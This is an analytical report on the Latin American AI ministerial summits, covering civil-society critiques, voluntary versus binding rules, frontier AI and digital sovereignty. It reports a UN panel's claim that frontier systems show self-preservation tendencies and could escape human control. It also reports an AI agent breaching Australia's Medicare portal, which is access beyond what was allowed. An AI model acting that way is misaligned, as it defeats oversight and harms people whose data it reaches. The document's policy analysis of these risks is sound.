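Globethics organised the Santo Domingo meeting with UNESCO and with support from OGTIC, the Dominican agency hosting the ministers. According to the agenda, Globethics' *Fortaleciendo las voces de la sociedad civil de América Latina* (2026), OGTIC's director gave one of the welcome speeches and Feinholz spoke remotely for UNESCO. These ties may have given civil society access it would otherwise have lacked, but they also make the praise for the declarations weaker evidence than praise from an independent meeting.

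Participants in the meeting had 90 minutes to hear a draft and discuss four broad themes, then ten minutes for conclusions and approval, so much of the substance must have come from the survey, the webinar and the written reviews. The final paper lists the Santo Domingo Declaration as a strength, but approval was scheduled before ministers adopted the declaration. The meeting therefore could not have judged the adopted text, though endorsers may have read it before signing.

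Apart from CAIDP, an international group, the 18 endorsers come from nine countries. Four are from Ecuador and three from the Dominican Republic, but none are from Uruguay, which hosted the second summit. No organisation from the English-speaking Caribbean endorsed the paper, and neither did Derechos Digitales. Groups that did not endorse it may have disagreed with it, lacked time or not been asked.

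Two of the endorsers, Chile's national AI centre and CAIDP, also produced indices that the paper uses as evidence. The paper calls CAIDP's index an independent assessment. Six of the eleven individuals who endorsed the paper have a CAIDP role. Because of these ties, the paper's agreement with the indices is not separate confirmation of them, though the ties do not make the indices wrong.

The Globethics position paper is good evidence that 18 organisations, some of them willing to work alongside UNESCO and the host government, still consider voluntary commitments insufficient. It cannot establish that binding rules would work better. It also cannot show how widely civil society shares the organisations' view, because participants chose to join and needed the time and means to do so. Globethics has also taken a position itself, arguing in its policy report *Caminos hacia la inclusión* that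 civil society is under-represented where critical decisions are made.

### Binding rules or voluntary ones

The main argument for binding rules is that governments can ignore voluntary commitments. Sequera Buzarquis points out that no independent institution has the authority to check whether states and companies keep these commitments on AI. The deadline of the summits' first roadmap, for example, passed without a ministerial review or any penalty. A treaty with a reporting cycle would at least require each state to account for what it had done.

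Governments can agree on voluntary texts faster than on binding ones. Twenty politically diverse governments adopted the Santiago Declaration at a two-day meeting. A text with sanctions would probably have taken years and attracted fewer signatures, and each country would then have had to ratify it. Some governments might also have demanded weaker content before accepting legal duties.

Countries also differ greatly in what they can enforce. Sequera Buzarquis favours stronger rules but warns that regulation often assumes mature institutions and stable administrations, which many countries in the Global South, including Paraguay, lack. She objects to importing the European Union's AI Act without adapting it. A small state that accepted demanding audit duties might breach them from the start.

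This is a better argument for longer deadlines and technical help than for having no obligations. Some obligations also require little capacity. A government can stop its own police from using facial recognition in public without building an audit laboratory, although supervising private companies would take a working regulator.

Globethics notes that the American Convention on Human Rights and the case law of the Inter-American Court already create obligations for states. Those obligations bind countries that have ratified the convention whenever their public bodies use AI, regardless of what ministers write in a declaration.

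Voluntary commitments can be stricter than those of the summits, and they can be evaluated externally without a treaty. In the Open Government Partnership (2025), 77 national governments develop commitments with civil society, and outside evaluators assess the results. The partnership says that jointly written commitments tend to be more ambitious and better implemented. But it is judging its own model, and governments that cooperate well with civil society may be the ones most likely to deliver anyway.

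Ministers could therefore provide much of what civil society wants from the summits by agreeing at the next one to publish drafts, open the working group to outside organisations and adopt public indicators. None of these steps would create a legal duty. But a declaration cannot ban police from scanning faces in a crowd, or give people a right to appeal when an algorithm wrongly denies them a benefit. Those measures need binding law, and national laws could probably provide them sooner than a regional treaty. Costa Rica's pending bill, for example, includes a right to contest automated decisions.

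## What experts say the declarations leave out: frontier AI and sovereignty

Ministers wrote very little at the summits about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. They were also inconsistent about sovereignty, a region's ability to build, run, audit and set rules for the technology it depends on. The only published criticism of a summit on either point seems to be a single remark about sovereignty by a Uruguayan professor. The arguments for paying more attention to frontier AI come from work that does not mention the summits.

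### What ministers wrote about

The last column relies on the OECD summary of the Santo Domingo Declaration and roadmap, which may leave out passing references.

| Subject | Santiago Declaration | Montevideo Declaration | 2024–2025 roadmap | Santo Domingo texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier or general-purpose models | No | No | Only as generative AI and large language models | No |
| Catastrophic risk or loss of control | No | No | No | No |
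| Safety testing of models | No | No | No | No |
| Inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Environment | As a principle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disinformation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sovereignty | "Autonomy and independence" instead | Yes | No | No |

Ministers came closest to addressing frontier AI in the Santiago Declaration. They wrote that many future scenarios were "aún impensados" (still unimagined) and that governments had to anticipate them with the best available evidence. They listed human oversight among their principles and treated due diligence to identify AI's harmful effects as an ethical minimum for companies and public bodies. A government could cite these passages to justify testing a powerful model before its release, but the ministers did not call for such tests.

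The 2024 texts contain more detail about the technology but no more about where it might lead. The word "safety" appears once in the Montevideo Declaration, in a list of areas that AI affects. In the first roadmap, ministers mention large language models twice, once for their electricity use and once as a reason for the region to acquire more computing power. None of the eleven products deals with AI systems that act against the wishes of their users or developers.

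The agenda has grown before. Disinformation does not appear in the Santiago Declaration, but one roadmap product covered it in 2024, and by 2026 it had its own group of specialists. Ministers could add frontier AI in the same way, starting with a study or a subgroup.

### The case for putting present harms first

Globethics defends this order of priorities in its 2026 position paper. The paper's endorsers want the region to attend "primarily to present, already materialized risks" because these already affect people. They also say the region should not neglect frontier models, agentic systems that act with little human intervention, or capabilities that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

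They cite figures from Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, as evidence of present harm. Identity fraud in the region grew by 137% during 2024, and incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) rose by 255% between 2023 and 2024. Sumsub has a commercial interest in concern about fraud, and it is hard to judge the scale of the fraud from growth rates without totals.

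UNESCO's Gisselle Burbano told SciDev.Net that AI could increase or reduce inequality in one of the world's most unequal regions, depending on how governments manage it. She considers women, Afro-Caribbean and indigenous communities, informal workers and children particularly exposed to biased algorithms, job losses and the environmental effects of digital infrastructure.

In practice, a working group whose first roadmap had no budget is unlikely to change how a company in California trains its models. It has a better chance of helping a ministry check an algorithm that allocates benefits.

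Luciana Benotti, who specialises in language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in what generative models produce, and that nobody in the field knows how to solve this. She fears that if schools and news organisations adopt AI tools carelessly, the tools could homogenise thinking, erase the region's historical memory and validate disinformation. She also said that AI is worsening the exploitation of workers, with technology graduates finding it harder to get junior jobs and experienced staff facing pressure to produce more.

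Benotti did not attend the Santo Domingo summit, and her remarks are more about AI in general than about the agreement. The only other people SciDev.Net interviewed for its article were Burbano, whose organisation supports the summits, and Federico Lecumberry, a Uruguayan professor who also did not attend. The article quotes no minister or civil society group. Three interviews are too few to show what experts across the region think of the agreement.

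However, Benotti's concern about jobs points to a gap in the texts. In Santiago, ministers called monitoring AI's impact on workers a priority. In the first roadmap, they cited an OECD estimate that automation puts more than 25% of the region's jobs at risk, compared with an OECD average of 14%. But neither of the roadmap's two products on skills and work would track what happens to jobs, and the OECD's list of outputs for 2026–2027 has nothing specific on employment or working conditions.

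Her examples also weaken the distinction between present harms and frontier AI. The tools that schools and newsrooms adopt often run on general-purpose models, and companies outside the region largely decide how those models behave.

### The case for governing more powerful systems

Casanueva Ojeda (2025) prioritizes future systems in *Situación global de las orientaciones y normativas para una IA segura*, published by the University of Chile. He wants the United Nations to lead the governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. He draws on a report from the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former assembly presidents. The council's expert panel warned that AGI could arrive this decade.

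According to the panel, frontier systems already show tendencies towards autonomy and self-preservation, so more capable ones could become uncontrollable without human oversight. They could also help people build weapons or attack power grids and banks. Countries and companies racing to be first have an incentive to put speed before safety. Casanueva adds that if rules differ between countries, developers will move to the countries with the weakest rules.

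He therefore proposes common standards under the UN, with an observatory, agreed risk thresholds and international certification. The panel also suggested a framework convention on AGI and a feasibility study for a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Casanueva's survey of AI policy in Latin America covers the regional AI index and several national bills but never mentions the summits, so it is not a criticism of the declarations. It does show that ministers could draw on international work on frontier AI by the time they met in Montevideo. In November 2023, the month after the Santiago summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in the United Kingdom on frontier AI. In May 2024, 27 countries agreed in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds.

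The paper has weaknesses as a guide to policy. Casanueva relies heavily on the council's report, and his contact address includes the name of the Millennium Project, whose director chaired the panel. He also dates the Paris AI summit a year too early. More importantly, his own account of the UN makes his solution, a UN body that certifies AI models, look unlikely. He calls the resolution that created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI governance disappointing because it is not binding, moves slowly and leaves out military uses. He blames a lack of consensus among member states, but a certification body would need much more consensus than that resolution did.

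### What the Medicare breach suggests

A 2026 incident in Australia tests both positions. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

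None of the leading frontier developers is based in Australia, so the breach makes it hard to treat frontier AI as a problem only for the countries that build it. An agent could reach a health ministry's portal in Latin America from abroad, even if the ministry had bought nothing from the agent's developer. The breach was also a harm that had already happened, so a government that follows Globethics in putting such harms first should now include those caused by frontier agents.

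The breach gives Casanueva's position only partial support. It did not require AGI, its effects were minor, and governments can respond to similar incidents without a new UN agency. One obvious failure was the delay in telling the government. A law requiring developers to report such breaches within days would have addressed that delay, and one country could pass it without waiting for a treaty.

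Some of the safeguards that Globethics recommends would probably have missed the breach as well. Public registers of government AI and impact assessments before deployment cover systems that an organisation has chosen to use, so they would not cover an agent that enters a portal uninvited. Globethics makes more relevant proposals for accountability rules suited to agentic systems and for regional testing in cooperation with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten countries agreed to launch at the Seoul summit.

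Governments could use the summits' plans for disinformation as a model for a playbook on AI security incidents, which would include a contact point in each country and a procedure for warning the others. A small Caribbean state has little leverage over a large AI company on its own, but it would have more if twenty governments demanded the same reporting terms.

### Sovereignty in the declarations

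For people in the region, sovereignty includes this kind of bargaining power. Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at the University of the Republic in Uruguay, told SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the Santo Domingo agreement. He considers it a key concept that implies using knowledge generated by and for the region. But he also called regional agreements fundamental because AI is a "geopolitical issue", and he welcomed the summit's work on disinformation.

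The OECD summary does not contain the word either. This is consistent with Lecumberry's claim but does not prove it, since a summary can easily omit one word. His absence from the summit matters little here because his claim is about the text, not the meeting.

In the Montevideo Declaration, ministers had already called the first roadmap an instrument "to strengthen the digital sovereignty of our region". A year earlier in Santiago, they had instead written about autonomy and independence in decisions about AI, along with home-grown solutions and shared computing power.

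If Lecumberry is right, ministers dropped the word "sovereignty" shortly before other regional bodies made it prominent. Diario Libre reported that the Ibero-American AI alliance, launched in November 2026, aims to strengthen digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. A month later, governments adopted eLAC2028, a digital and AI agenda, under ECLAC. TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026) describes digital sovereignty as a regional priority of the agenda, and Rodríguez presents it as an attempt to move from consuming technology to producing value.

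The change in Santo Domingo seems to have no public explanation. The word may have been too divisive for a text that needed broad agreement. Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the Ibero-American alliance, but it is unclear whether sovereignty was the reason. Still, 24 countries approved eLAC2028, so many governments in the region were evidently comfortable with an agenda that the press described in these terms.

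### Does the infrastructure pillar supply the substance?

What the declarations leave out depends on how sovereignty is defined, and definitions vary. The UN Development Programme's *Los Retos de la Gobernanza Digital en América Latina y el Caribe* (2026) groups "strategic sovereignty" with data governance and public digital infrastructure. Globethics uses "technological sovereignty" more broadly. The table compares Globethics's requests with the nearest items in the two roadmaps, using the OECD's list of outputs for 2026.

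| Meaning of sovereignty | What Globethics wants | Nearest roadmap item |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Shared high-performance computing, open to countries with little of their own | Study of demand and ways to share facilities (2024); studies and workshops on infrastructure (2026) |
| Control of data | Consent and a share of the benefits when AI developers use indigenous languages and culture | Recommendations on training data (2024); regional data infrastructure standard (2026) |
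| Languages | Measurement of AI performance by language, targets for coverage and a fund for training texts | None |
| Independent auditing | Regional testing, and audit laboratories that countries recognise mutually | Optional method for designing and supervising regulation (2024) |
| A voice in technical standards | Public funding for representatives at international standards bodies | None |

The infrastructure pillar therefore provides part of the substance, mainly on computing and data, but most of it is preparatory. For example, a study of computing demand does not give a researcher in Honduras access to computing power. The data infrastructure standard might do more if it helped countries pool data or change suppliers.

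Better infrastructure alone would not solve the language problems. The Globethics paper points out that developers train the dominant models mostly on English and on material from the Global North, and that the models perform unevenly in the region's languages, which include hundreds of indigenous languages as well as creoles. Benotti's warning about homogenised thinking is partly about the same models.

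Technical standards are a separate problem, because few people from the region sit on the bodies that write them, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The work takes years of continuous attendance, and almost all the documents are in English. A country could own a data centre and still have to follow technical rules it had no part in writing.

Some work on languages is going ahead outside the roadmaps. Digital Watch's *New UNESCO and CENIA agreement targets AI literacy and ethical standards* describes a partnership between UNESCO and CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. Its early results include Latam-GPT, the first open large language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, which is meant to help education ministries. Through this partnership, UNESCO is supporting a form of technological sovereignty.

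Globethics also proposes that international cooperation should aim at technological sovereignty through four "measurable" lines of action:

1. Funding for regional computing infrastructure.
2. Independent capacity to audit and evaluate AI systems.
3. Programmes to train, exchange and retain specialists in AI ethics and governance, with scholarships and incentives to return home.
4. Use of UNESCO's readiness assessment (RAM) as a common way to identify each country's gaps.

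The paper gives no amounts, targets or dates for these, so they have the same weakness as the first roadmap. The readiness assessments are the easiest to count, but they do not supply the missing capacity. Auditing may offer the most control for the money. A laboratory with enough access can test a foreign model without the region having to build a competing one, and its findings would give a government grounds to refuse a faulty product.

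### Cost, small markets and outside partners

Latin America and the Caribbean attracts only 1.12% of world AI investment but accounts for 14% of global visits to AI services, according to the 2025 Latin American AI index figures cited in ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital durante la Asamblea* (2026).

The investment gap supports Lecumberry's concern about dependence, but it also shows how expensive self-sufficiency would be. The region is less weak in research than in investment. Casanueva Ojeda cites the 2024 edition of the index, which put the region's share of global scientific collaborations on AI at 7.53% between 2018 and 2022.

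ECLAC's Marco Llinás has a more modest idea of sovereignty. At the São Paulo conference that adopted eLAC2028, he said that Latin America doesn't need to be present at every link in the AI chain, only where it has the greatest advantages. He sees potential in applications for sectors such as farming, and in cheap, clean energy that could attract data centres. He defines digital sovereignty as a greater capacity to decide, with governments able to make informed purchases and avoid depending on their AI suppliers. He recommends having several technology partners and working together on computing networks, 24 Horas reported. Experts at a September 2026 debate in New York asked how countries could strengthen digital sovereignty without limiting access to global innovation, according to Expreso's *ONU aborda la soberanía digital y la gobernanza de la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

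The argument from cost is strongest for small states. Brazil might be able to pay for a large national computing centre, but Saint Lucia would have to share a regional one or rent capacity from a foreign company. Sharing is also difficult because governments must agree on who pays, who gets priority and which country hosts the machines. The host would also have to supply the electricity and water. Globethics warns that data centres are already increasing demand for water where it is scarce.

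Hosting a data centre does not give a country control. Llinás said that countries should have some room to manage the data in these facilities, not merely provide land for them. A foreign-owned centre could add a great deal of computing power in a country while leaving the government as dependent as before.

Globethics also accepts outside money, and wants frontier developers that benefit from the region's data and markets to help pay for closing its AI gaps and for a fund to digitise indigenous and creole languages. This could support work that small markets would never fund, but it would also give those companies influence over projects meant to reduce dependence on them. As a safeguard, Globethics proposes that local institutions and community leaders manage the language fund.

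ECLAC may be a better forum than the summits for shared computing. The 36 goals of eLAC2028 cover the capacities needed to create AI infrastructure, and Globethics itself recommends aligning computing projects with ECLAC's agenda to avoid duplication. Independent auditing fits the summits better, because regulators would need it to check whether companies and public bodies follow the ethical principles ministers have endorsed.
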